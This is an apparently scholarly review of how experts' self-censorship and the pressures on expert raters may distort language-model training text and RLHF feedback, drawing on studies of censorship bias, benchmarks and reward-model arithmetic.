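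Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that the researchers suspect the cause is ordinary training, not deliberate manipulation of the models. He quotes their concern that the process "severs information and opinion from their source." Someone who reads a party newspaper can discount its views because they know the source, but a chatbot user who receives the same views in neutral prose sees no byline. A reader of the sleep researcher's signed review could at least find out who funds her work.

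### One language in two scripts

Differences between Chinese and English answers could be partly due to translation. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt avoided this problem in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (*Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2025) by asking questions in Chinese twice, once in the simplified characters of mainland China and once in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The words and grammar were the same, but the models had learned the simplified characters from more heavily censored text.

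The term "censorship bias" refers to the effect of training a model on the text that remains after censorship, including self-censorship. In one example, when asked in simplified Chinese characters to describe the Uyghurs, ChatGPT described their language, farming and festivals, and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in traditional characters, it described mass detention and genocide.

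The full test covered seven Western models and more than a thousand subjects that are sensitive in China, including the names of 500 political prisoners. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues asked the models about 491 ordinary nouns. If censorship caused the differences between the scripts, they should have appeared in answers about the sensitive subjects but not the nouns.

The results were less consistent than the example. When the questions were in Chinese, four of the seven models gave significantly more neutral answers in simplified characters than in traditional ones, as expected if critical and enthusiastic opinions were both missing from the training text. A program the researchers had trained to recognize censored writing also flagged significantly more simplified than traditional answers for four models, but not the same four. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed both effects,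 and both also gave more neutral answers in simplified characters when asked about the ordinary nouns. For the two Claude models, the program flagged many traditional answers and almost no simplified ones, the reverse of the prediction.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that every model showed some evidence of censorship bias. This conclusion is generous, because they counted any significant difference in refusals between the scripts as possible evidence, even though the models refused more often overall in traditional characters. They acknowledge that cultural differences and unequal amounts of text could also produce gaps between the scripts. They also say they can make only limited causal claims without the companies' training data. Differences were more common on the sensitive subjects than on the nouns, which favors their explanation. But the study can't separate self-censorship from deletion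 by a censor, since both leave the same gap.

### From state media to professions

The finding that changing the training text changes a model's answers also applies to text written by experts, because the training algorithm has no information about why an author wrote a sentence. The same sentence in the same context has the same effect on the weights whether a propaganda official or a nervous grant applicant wrote it.

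The influence is probably weaker for experts than for state-controlled media. A ministry can make hundreds of newspapers print the same wording, while experts write their own articles and, as the surveys of academics suggest, feel pressure from several directions. A profession can drift toward unanimity if each person waits for others to speak first, and a clinical guideline gives everyone some common phrases, but this is much looser than central control. The penalties are also weaker. A sleep researcher who speaks up risks losing a grant rather than going to prison, so more doubters are likely to publish something.

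A statistician, a retired psychiatrist or a researcher in a country with different funders can also criticize the drug openly, often in English and about the same trials. A model trained on their writing would have examples of the doubt even if every grant applicant kept quiet. Outside criticism helps most with widely used drugs, and there may be none on a question that only thirty people understand.

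Professional distortion could nevertheless be harder to find and remove than state censorship. Ahmed and colleagues checked Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules, and found text from 325 of them. A developer could exclude those websites, but nobody has a similar list of insincere review articles. For China, researchers can also compare a model's answers across languages or scripts, but sleep medicine has no second literature written without the professional pressure.

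The retraining experiment also tested only some of the ways text can mislead. Waight and colleagues added scripted articles, which most resembles making false claims and repeating them. Their wider argument includes criticism suppressed by governments, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of its absence. A more direct test of self-censorship would take a public corpus, delete most of the articles that question a particular drug, and train one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one. Any difference in their answers beyond the normal variation between training runs would show the effect of leaving those articles out.

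### Knowledge that experts share by talking

A view can be missing from the text even when nobody has a reason to hide it. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational wave physicists, once sent some of them a paper by a physics professor. The paper argued that the standard detectors, which send light through tubes with the air pumped out, could not detect the waves as physicists believed. One of them remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but none of them planned to follow it up.

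*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) lists the physicists' reasons. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had little record of scientific achievement. The journal's authors mostly cited one another. The style seemed wrong, and the paper belonged to a familiar kind of attack on relativity that the field had stopped taking seriously. Collins added that the physicists' training had taught them where to direct their attention.

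Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make these judgments mainly through conversation in small groups, where language models are absent. The physicists didn't write a rebuttal to the paper because they had better things to do, not because they were afraid to criticize it. As a result, their reasons for ignoring its published argument against the detectors weren't in print until a sociologist asked for them.

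The effect on a model could be small. A paper that everyone ignores attracts few citations and little discussion, so it contributes little to the model's predictions. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach judgments similar to the experts' from this written record, but they object that a rule against rarely mentioned ideas would also exclude every new discovery. The missing reasons matter more when a user gives the model the paper and asks whether it is sound. The physicists' answers show how experts would handle that request, but they don't show how a model would handle it.

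Practical knowledge can also go unwritten. When a powerful type of carbon dioxide laser was new, scientists who built one from the circuit diagram would naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench. The laser failed because this made the wire to the electrode too long. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, sometimes without knowing why it mattered. The explanation, which involves the wire's inductance, was published only later.

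In this case the text was eventually completed, and a model that is good at physics might work out the problem with the wire without it. A model would find it harder to infer from first principles what colleagues think of one another's work. Collins and Thorne also expect that models could one day take part in experts' conversations, but they warn that indiscriminate recording of speech would lack the boundaries that expert groups place around their discussions. Such recording could also make experts more guarded, since their casual remarks would become public.

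### Formal and informal sources

Experts may use blogs, forums or social media to say some of what they leave out of their articles. Whether this helps a model depends partly on how it learns from sources that disagree. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this question, used conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, written in different styles. A newspaper-style text might give one birthplace for a person, and a social media post another. The researchers trained existing models on both versions, then checked which version's facts the models rated as more likely.

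Llama-2-7B favored facts in newspaper style over those in social media style in 60.7 percent of cases, and facts in scientific report style over those in social media style in 59.1 percent. Newspapers and scientific reports were about even. Pythia-6.9B favored newspaper style over social media style more often, in 77.3 percent of cases, and this preference grew with model size across the Pythia models.

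Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to favor a style because texts in that style usually agree with other texts. To test this, they added neutral biographies that supported either the newspaper version or the novel-style version. When both had equal support, the models no longer preferred the newspaper version. When nine neutral texts supported the novel-style version for every one that supported the newspaper version, they preferred the novel-style version.

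This is a sensible way to learn birthplaces, since newspapers are usually more careful than novels, but it could work badly for opinions that experts feel pressure to hide. Formal articles carry an expert's name and reach the editors and funders who can punish her, so they may be her least candid writing. If experts express their doubts in informal posts and repeat the safe view in formal articles, a model could give less weight to the posts that would correct the articles. It might even learn from the disagreement that the informal style is unreliable.

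That is an inference from invented birth dates and employers, which each have one right answer and involve no judgment. Li and colleagues trained existing models further instead of pretraining new ones, and caution that the results may not apply to real text.

Later studies have mostly examined sources that a model receives in the prompt, as when a chatbot searches the web before answering. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, places and events. The models generally favored government sources over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media users. An academic title gave an individual only a slight advantage in most models, so a model might not favor a professor's frank post much over anyone else's.

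Repetition could overturn this order. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favored it over a government table that appeared once. Listing two users above one copy of the table had little effect, so the models were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of supporters. The researchers greatly reduced the effect of repetition in one small model with extra training and an instruction to consider credibility, which suggests that developers could reduce it too. Without such a correction, a chatbot that retrieves five websites paraphrasing one guideline might give them too much weight, though the experiment tested only exact repetition.

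*The SMeL Test* (2025) also found that no model it tested consistently relied on the trustworthy source when sources in the prompt contradicted each other. Llama models tended to follow whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often followed the last.

Informal text can correct the formal record only if experts are franker in it, and the evidence that they are is mixed. In the 2026 survey of American faculty, more respondents were holding back public comments outside their work than were holding back research. Anonymous forums may be more candid, but readers can't easily tell which users are experts. The frankest expert writing described so far, the messages about the origin of SARS-CoV-2, came from a private chat, and such chats don't normally end up on the web pages that developers collect training text from.

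## How expert feedback is collected and where it can be distorted

The imaginary sleep researcher was giving expert feedback when she graded a confident answer above the cautious one she thought was better. A typical expert feedback project recruits specialists and gives them written guidelines and a trial task. It then collects their answers, ratings or rubrics, checks how well the specialists agree, and settles disputes before anyone trains or tests a model on the result.

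Developers publish little of the expert feedback they train on, so the clearest descriptions come from tests that experts helped to build. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians apply criteria to models' answers about health. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the published grades. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes another OpenAI test, which compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 2,500 difficult academic questions with short answers.

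| Test | Experts | Anonymity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians, 186 of whom appear in the published grades | Published grades carry anonymous ID numbers | Physicians split on 22.5% of cases |
| GDPval | Professionals with at least 4 years' experience, and 14 on average | Published tasks omit details that could identify their authors | Graders agreed 71% of the time |
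| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees | Contributors give their names and affiliations | An estimated 15.4% of questions |

The percentages aren't comparable. A HealthBench physician decides whether an answer meets one criterion, while a GDPval grader compares whole pieces of work.

### Recruitment and anonymity

To work on GDPval, professionals needed a strong résumé and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10 percent of applicants contributed tasks to the full set. These checks keep out unqualified people, but they also let the people running the project know who the experts are. Removing identifying details before publication hides the experts from the public but not from the client. HealthBench's ID numbers probably also hide its physicians only from the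 public, since somebody had to recruit them and verify their qualifications.

The sleep researcher might worry about her colleagues, her client or both. Anonymous publication would ease her worry about her colleagues if she knew about it before she graded and believed it. In a specialty of thirty people, though, colleagues might still recognize her from her reasoning, and GDPval's graders had to justify their choices in detail. The claim that being identifiable changes what experts report in these projects is inferred from how people behave elsewhere. For example, students shifted their answers when Braghieri told them that others would see what they had said.

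*Humanity's Last Exam* records each contributor's name and institution "to maintain accountability and accuracy." Some sample questions appear in the paper with the contributor's first name, last initial and university. A contributor whose answer contradicts her own published work might have to explain why.

However, the exam also gives experts a reason to reveal what the literature leaves out. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone with an accepted question. They accepted answers based on unpublished research, but considered a question only if leading models failed it. A model that has learned the textbooks will tend to repeat their mistakes, so an expert who knows of a mistake could win money by asking about it. The same filter also lets through questions submitted with wrong answers, because a model that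 answers correctly will appear to fail.

### Guidelines and rubrics

Human reviewers then checked the questions the models had failed. They were instructed to discard questions about morality and to reject anything subjective. In fields such as psychology and philosophy, they usually checked whether the contributor's explanation cited a book, a paper or a standard theory. This is a sensible way to catch invented answers, but it makes the accepted answer depend on what experts have already said in public. A psychologist with a private doubt that nobody has published would have little to cite.

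Guidelines can also keep an expert's belief out of her feedback even when she is honest. Suppose a rubric awards a point if the answer "states that the drug is recommended for chronic insomnia." The sleep researcher can truthfully mark the criterion as met even if she thinks the recommendation is a mistake, because she is judging only whether the answer contains the statement. Her doubt could influence the scores only when somebody writes the rubric, and the writer's choice then affects the score of every answer.

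*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a benchmark in which expert-written criteria made automated judges about 27 percent more accurate than model-written criteria did. The survey also describes ProfBench, whose organizers barred its 38 experts from using language models. An expert who pastes in a chatbot's criteria isn't reporting her own views, even if she feels no social pressure to hide them.

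Some projects ask a second expert to check the rubric. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, other specialists marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a short written reason. They agreed 93.9 percent of the time. But they judged only whether the existing criteria were well constructed, accurate and relevant, so their agreement doesn't show what they would have written themselves. If the rubric's writer left out a criterion for mentioning the weak long-term evidence, a reviewer could honestly approve all the others.

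Instructions can also influence raters in less obvious ways. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite research documenting "instruction bias," in which the wording chosen by a dataset's creators influences the people who label it. Experts who hope for more work also have a reason to read the guidelines for signs of what the client wants and then suppress their own opinions, but it is only an inference that they do.

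GDPval's organizers showed graders unlabeled work so that they couldn't easily tell whether a person or a model had produced it. But according to Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, which could reveal the source. A grader who recognized a model's work might favor it to please OpenAI, or mark it down because she feared for jobs in her occupation, though nobody has shown that either happened.

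### Trial tasks, pay and retention

Developers have long selected raters partly by how well they agree. Lodoen and Orchard report that for GPT-3, OpenAI chose annotators who agreed with one another 76 percent of the time. Other researchers relied on a "super group" whose answers closely matched those of experts. These are early examples, and most of the annotators were crowd workers.

GDPval relied more on the organizers' judgment of quality. At first, researchers read every task themselves and promoted people who consistently wrote good ones to reviewer. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who could recommend others for promotion. Advancement, as documented, therefore depended on the opinion of people higher up, but it is unknown whether any expert changed an answer to impress them.

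Selecting experts can distort the feedback even if every expert is candid. Suppose that, according to the answer key for a trial task, the insomnia drug works in the long term, and the company rejects applicants who disagree. The remaining raters may all sincerely believe the drug works, but their views no longer represent those of the specialty. An applicant who doubts the drug can get the job only by giving an answer she doesn't believe, and she then knows what the company expects.

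Paying raters for agreement would create a stronger incentive. In a hypothetical example, raters choose between answers A and B and get a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, and 70 percent of them privately prefer A. If everybody expects the others to be candid, even the 30 percent who prefer B should choose A, since it gives them a 70 percent chance of the bonus. If everybody wrongly expects the others to choose B, they should all choose B, and they would all get the bonus. Because of this pluralistic ignorance, the training data would show perfect agreement on an answer that most of the experts think is worse. However, economists have also designed payments meant to reward candor.

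Fatigue, deadlines and other working conditions could also change what raters reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes ways to test for this but doesn't show that it happens. It also points out that raters who work under the same conditions may err together, which reduces the effective sample size. By a standard formula, if the errors of 100 raters have a correlation of 0.1, their average is about as precise as that of nine independent raters.

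### Agreement checks and adjudication

Organizers usually have two or more experts judge some of the same material to see how often they agree. The HealthBench data contain 60,896 judgments by physicians, typically two per case. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that the identity of the physician explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in these judgments and the choice of criterion explained 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent depended on the particular case. Few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient, and removing the judgments of the seven most unusual ones lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

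This is reassuring about individual bias, but comparing raters with one another can't reveal a distortion caused by pressure they all share. If every physician gave slightly higher grades to answers that follow official guidelines, the differences between physicians would stay the same.

The odds of disagreement among physicians more than doubled when a health question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but didn't rise when the medicine itself was uncertain. This is rather surprising, since one might expect opinions to diverge most where the evidence is unsettled. Perhaps, under the criteria, physicians were judging whether the answer acknowledged the uncertainty, which they can agree about whatever they think of the treatment. They may also have fallen back on a conventional answer that was easy to defend. The study wasn't designed to distinguish these explanations.

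A comparison between groups under different pressure would be more informative. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, came close to this by having two groups of doctors grade the same answers. One group was mostly residents, who are still in training, and the other was mostly more senior doctors. Their agreement averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If junior doctors were much more afraid to contradict guidelines, the groups would probably differ on criteria about those guidelines. But a gap could also come from their difference in experience, and pressure that affected both groups equally would leave no gap.

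When experts disagree, the people building a dataset have to decide which judgments to keep. HealthBench's published data include the individual grades, so outsiders can study where graders disagreed. In GDPval, each task received at least three reviews, and a reviewer sent comments to the task's writer until the task met the project's standards. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, experts audited samples of 200 questions, and the original question writers could reply.

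Replies considerably lowered the measured disagreement. In a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the exam's organizers put expert disagreement at about 18 percent. It would have been 25 percent if they had counted every question that even one reviewer objected to. They say a reviewer sometimes found a decades-old paper or a basic concept that others had missed. Discussion can therefore correct a mistaken objection, but it can also pressure a dissenter who is right into giving in, especially if she faces a famous author. There is no evidence that this happened here. Recording each expert's vote before the discussion would at least preserve the original objection.

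### Tasks with checkable answers

Most of the tasks in these projects give experts little reason to hide their views. One question in *Humanity's Last Exam* asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. An anatomist may answer incorrectly, but her answer is unlikely to turn her colleagues against her. By excluding ethics and personal interpretation, the organizers also excluded much of what experts might be afraid to discuss.

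GDPval's tasks include revenue forecasts, competitive analyses and redesigns of industrial workspaces. Graders weighed style and appearance as well as correctness, so the answers weren't all checkable. But when graders preferred the human professional's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. A grader can point to a missing file or a wrong total without revealing her values.

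Grading with HealthBench requires more judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify its criteria, and by majority vote the models labeled about 70 percent normative, meaning they required an evaluation and not just a check of a fact or a procedure. The models differed a lot in how often they used that label. But a criterion can require judgment without exposing the expert to social risk. Doctors may disagree about whether an answer should have sent a patient with chest pain to the emergency room sooner, for example, but neither view would normally damage a career.

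The problem is therefore probably concentrated in a small share of expert work, such as ratings of answers about disputed treatments, drug policy or the taboo conclusions that Clark and colleagues studied. Errors in those ratings could still matter to people who ask about these topics, and a low average error rate across the dataset wouldn't rule them out.

### How misreported ratings affect a reward model

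Suppose 70 percent of the raters privately prefer answer A, the cautious answer about the insomnia drug, to answer B, the confident one. If 40 percent of those who prefer A report B because it looks safer to endorse, and everyone who prefers B says so, reported support for A is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out, the difference between the reward model's scores for two answers determines how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. If a share *p* of the raters choose A, the difference that fits their choices best is

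score of A − score of B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This quantity, called the log-odds, is zero if the raters are evenly divided, positive if most choose A and negative if most choose B. It would be ln(0.7/0.3), or +0.85, with candid ratings, but is ln(0.42/0.58), or −0.32, with the misreported ones. Because the sign has changed, further training would make the language model more likely to give the confident answer that most of its raters think is worse.

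Many projects take a majority vote instead of using every rating. If five raters are drawn at random, the chance that at least three choose A falls from 0.84 to 0.35. Reported support for A drops below one half once more than two-sevenths of its supporters (about 29 percent) misreport, so the reversal doesn't require two-fifths of them to do so.

Random error is much less harmful. Suppose two-fifths of each answer's supporters accidentally record the other answer. A loses 28 of its 70 percentage points but gains 12 from B, which leaves it with 54 percent.

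| | Reported support for A | Score difference | Chance that a majority of 5 picks A | Chance that a majority of 101 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is candid | 70% | +0.85 | 0.84 | Over 0.99 |
| Two-fifths of all raters make random errors | 54% | +0.16 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Two-fifths of A's supporters report B | 42% | −0.32 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

If each rater errs with probability *e*, A's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. The lead stays positive as long as raters are right more often than not (*e* below one half). Hiring more raters then helps, because their errors increasingly cancel out. But if the errors all favor B, hiring more raters only makes the wrong result more certain.

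The arithmetic treats each pair of answers separately, but a real reward model generalizes from many pairs and may exaggerate a pattern in them. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of two responses contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. Reward models trained on the full set favored jargon much more than people did, and on test pairs that differed mainly in jargon, their rankings differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The researchers didn't prove that the small imbalance in the data caused the larger one in the models. But if it did, a slight excess of votes for confident answers could teach a reward model to favor a confident tone on subjects where nobody felt pressure.

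Developers might not notice when experts choose answers that are safer for their reputations, because rating guidelines are unlikely to warn against it. Lambert observes that some biases in preference data come from human habits that no one would think to cover in the criteria given to raters.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some ratings may come from people who have no preference to report or hide. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF often treats such ratings as human values. They draw on decades of survey research, which has found that people without an opinion on a question often answer it anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers "non-attitudes."

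The clearest example comes from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations. One person saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and thought that in another 14 the person had constructed a preference on the spot. For example, someone rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

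These were ordinary annotators, but specialists could respond the same way. If the sleep researcher has to choose between two nearly identical paragraphs about kidney stones, she may have no view and just pick one. Her choice adds noise, but it isn't preference falsification, because she has no preference to hide. A "no preference" option would help in this situation, but not when an expert is hiding a preference.

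Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. People whose ratings were less consistent also rated the prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100 on average, so the inconsistency was not just random noise around a shared opinion. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

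That figure may overstate the effect of filtering. In a simulation described in the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, 17 would be about 11 percent, and only the two counts combined would come close to 18.6 percent.

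Their measure of consistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A theme can contain both harmless and dangerous prompts, so a careful rater who distinguishes between them may look less consistent than one who condemns them all. This could partly explain why the consistent raters were stricter. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

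### Why consistency checks miss falsification

To find unreliable raters, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each person some items twice, or in different words. The sleep researcher would do well on this test because she remembers what she published and why she is being careful, so she will choose the confident answer every time. A candid rater who is torn between the two answers would look less reliable. If the developer gave consistent raters more weight, it could therefore favor the people who falsify.

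The researchers describe a similar problem, in which a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" gives stable ratings even if the developer meant something else. They suggest interviewing raters and comparing how different groups respond to the same items. An interview might uncover an innocent misunderstanding, but the sleep researcher has the same reason to hide her doubt from an interviewer who works for her client.

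Checking agreement between raters doesn't solve the problem either, because severe falsification can increase agreement. In the example with 70 percent support for A, two candid raters chosen at random would agree 58 percent of the time. If two-fifths of A's supporters report B, agreement falls to 51 percent. If four-fifths do, it rises to 76 percent, and if all of them do, it reaches 100 percent. A company that saw agreement climb from 58 to 76 percent after revising its guidelines might conclude that the new guidelines were clearer, even if they had instead made the experts more afraid to disagree.

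### Raters who want to steer the model

A rater may also misreport because she wants to influence the model's answers. A psychiatrist who wants chatbots to discourage sleeping pills might give the lowest grade to every answer that mentions them favorably, including those she thinks are fairly good. In Kuran's terms, she is pursuing intrinsic utility, while the sleep researcher is protecting her reputation.

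A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by exaggerating her preference about a feature of the answers that no one, including her, really cares about. This gives her more influence over the features she does care about.

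Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/*k* of the average satisfaction that the best model would provide, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater works badly if the other nine want the opposite, as does choosing between two fixed options that nobody likes.

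The method avoids the worst cases by making further assumptions and using a median, which limits how much a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three raters want a model's caution set at 2, 5 and 9. If the developer takes the average, the third rater can get the setting she wants by reporting 20 instead of 9, which raises the average from 5.3 to 9. The median would stay at 5 however high a number she reported. The full method combines medians with deliberately pessimistic estimates of what raters want. It is only approximately strategyproof, but the remaining incentive to misreport shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

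In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied two other strategyproof rules. In one, raters vote separately on each choice the model faces, and only the direction of a vote counts, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. In the other, the developer picks a rater at random and follows that rater's preferences. Both papers assume that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the answers. They prove what strategic raters could achieve under that assumption, but don't measure how many experts rate strategically.

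None of these rules would make the sleep researcher more candid. Suppose five raters privately want caution levels of 8, 7, 7, 3 and 2, so the median is 7. If the three who want the most caution all report 3 to protect themselves, the median falls to 3. Each of them wanted a more cautious model but gave up a little influence over it for that protection. A strategyproof rule ensures that raters can't bring the model's behavior closer to what they want by misreporting. But the sleep researcher benefits from misreporting because of what people think when they see her name beside the grade, and that doesn't depend on how the developer combines the grades.

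## Whether trained models can recover beliefs their text conceals

The sleep researcher's article and her grade both favor the insomnia drug, but a model also learns from text that other people wrote under less pressure, such as retired scientists' memoirs, anonymous forum complaints, and private emails that became public. A model trained on all of this might infer what the signed articles leave out.

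### What text gives away about its author

The optimistic argument is that predicting the next word of a text is easier if you know who is writing, what that person believes and who will read it. A psychiatrist with doubts about a drug would continue the words "After the first month, the drug" differently in a signed review and in an anonymous post. A model that tracks both the author's belief and the setting should therefore predict better than one that doesn't. It could learn how scientists write when they are less sure than they sound from cases in which both their published and private statements are available, such as the paper on the origin of SARS-CoV-2 and its authors' messages. It might then recognize the same evasive wording in a field where no private messages have come out.

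Suppose that 40 percent of sleep researchers doubt the drug. Thirty percent of the doubters' reviews report the guideline's recommendation without comment, compared with 10 percent of the believers' reviews. A review that does this has a 67 percent chance of coming from a doubter. To make this inference, however, a model needs at least rough estimates of all three percentages from outside knowledge, as any other reader would.

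There is some evidence that models represent a text's author. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found that political perspectives correspond to directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Much simpler programs can also detect what people don't mean to reveal. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that basic statistical models could infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments. These models learned from users who had labeled themselves by stating their traits, and experts who hide a doubt rarely provide such a label.

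Trying to hide information can leave traces of it in the text. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word and told them to write a story without revealing it. Most of the stories drifted toward the word. A model with the word "lighthouse" wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. When the models were told to actively hide the word, the stories moved away from it instead. A model hiding "patience" had a man hurl a plate at the wall and speed down a highway. Guesses about these stories were right less often than chance, and reversing them recovered most of the signal.

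That works only if the reader knows to reverse them. A review might avoid long-term use because its author is hiding doubts or because its author finds the subject dull. The writers in this experiment were also models, which may be worse at hiding their beliefs than a professor who has done it for thirty years.

Text can also pass on a belief that it rarely states. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of about 343 reactions expressed one belief about the self, such as being incapable, but at most 1.2 percent of them contained words naming it. The models then answered a questionnaire with six possible replies to each question. On kinds of question not covered in training, they chose the reply that matched the trained belief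 31 to 41 percent of the time, up from 17 percent.

The training also changed how the models answered factual questions. Models trained on the belief that they were incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on questions that both could answer correctly. Wu and colleagues also trained models on only the half of the sentences that revealed the belief least. The effect was somewhat smaller overall but spread to the new kinds of question in the same proportion.

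If this holds for beliefs about drugs, a specialist's passing remarks could make a model more skeptical even if she never states her doubts. But an expert who hides a doubt tries to write as if she didn't have it. The experiment didn't test this kind of concealment, because another language model wrote every reaction to fit an assigned belief. If the sleep researcher hid her doubts well, a model trained on her writing would presumably learn the confidence she was faking. If her doubts sometimes showed, her writing would reflect both beliefs, and Wu and colleagues found that mixing in replies from a second belief weakened the effect.

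### What no predictor can recover

The optimistic argument fails when different beliefs produce the same text. The two fields of 1,000 experts described earlier held different beliefs but left identical records. Training on either record would produce the same model, so a larger model or a longer training run would not reveal which beliefs the experts held.

A large field with many secret doubters should produce more odd phrasing, bitter memoirs and leaks than one with few, so the text of the two fields should differ. But a specialty of thirty people may never produce a memoir. Memoirs are also a biased sample, because the people who write them had something to confess and were willing to confess it. A model that learned from memoirs how often experts hide their doubts might conclude that concealment is more common than it is.

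Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that experts share some of what they know, such as which papers to ignore, only in conversation. A model trained on text can't recover that knowledge by analyzing evasive wording.

### Group opinion inside models and in their answers

Even if a model has picked up what a group thinks, its answers may not show it. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang measured this gap for 22 demographic groups in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (ICLR 2026). They prompted models to answer survey questions as a member of a group, then trained a probe, a small statistical model, to predict the group's actual answers from the models' activations. On new questions, the probe's predictions matched the human answers 52 to 66 percent better than the models' own outputs did.

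The information appeared in the models' middle layers and was still present in the last layer. The researchers traced its loss to the final step, which converts activations into word probabilities. This looks more like an inaccurate conversion than concealment.

The method is hard to apply to experts because the probe had to be trained on known survey answers before it could be used on the model's activations. To build one for sleep researchers' private views, someone would first need candid answers from a good number of sleep researchers. And if people shade their answers to a pollster, a probe that matches the survey more closely is better at predicting the shaded answers, not necessarily the private views.

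It may be possible to estimate group opinion more accurately without examining a model's internals. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer with the percentages it states when asked how a group's answers are distributed. The stated percentages were closer to real survey results. This suggests asking a chatbot what share of sleep researchers have doubts about a drug, rather than what sleep researchers think of it. It's unclear whether the chatbot's figure would be accurate, because the paper tested opinions that surveys had measured. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses signals inside models to improve predictions of party preference, which polls also record.

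Pluralistic ignorance is a harder test, because the model has to estimate what people think other people think. A survey asked residents of 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income each month to fight global warming, and what share of people in their country they thought would. On average, they underestimated that share by 29 percentage points. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to estimate the average guess in each country.

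| Model | Average error from the country's name alone | Average error when also told how many people were willing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 points | 5.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 points | 5.4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 points | 13.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 points | 14.9 points |

The two better models could evidently estimate fairly well how far people underestimate one another. Given the full set of facts about each country, Claude did about as well as a regression fitted to survey data from other countries. The survey's results may have been in the training data for Claude and Llama, which ran past its publication. Powdthavee and Geiger think this is unlikely to explain the accuracy, partly because the errors hardly changed when they attached the wrong country's name to a set of facts. All the models did worse on poorer and less connected countries, which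 probably contribute less text.

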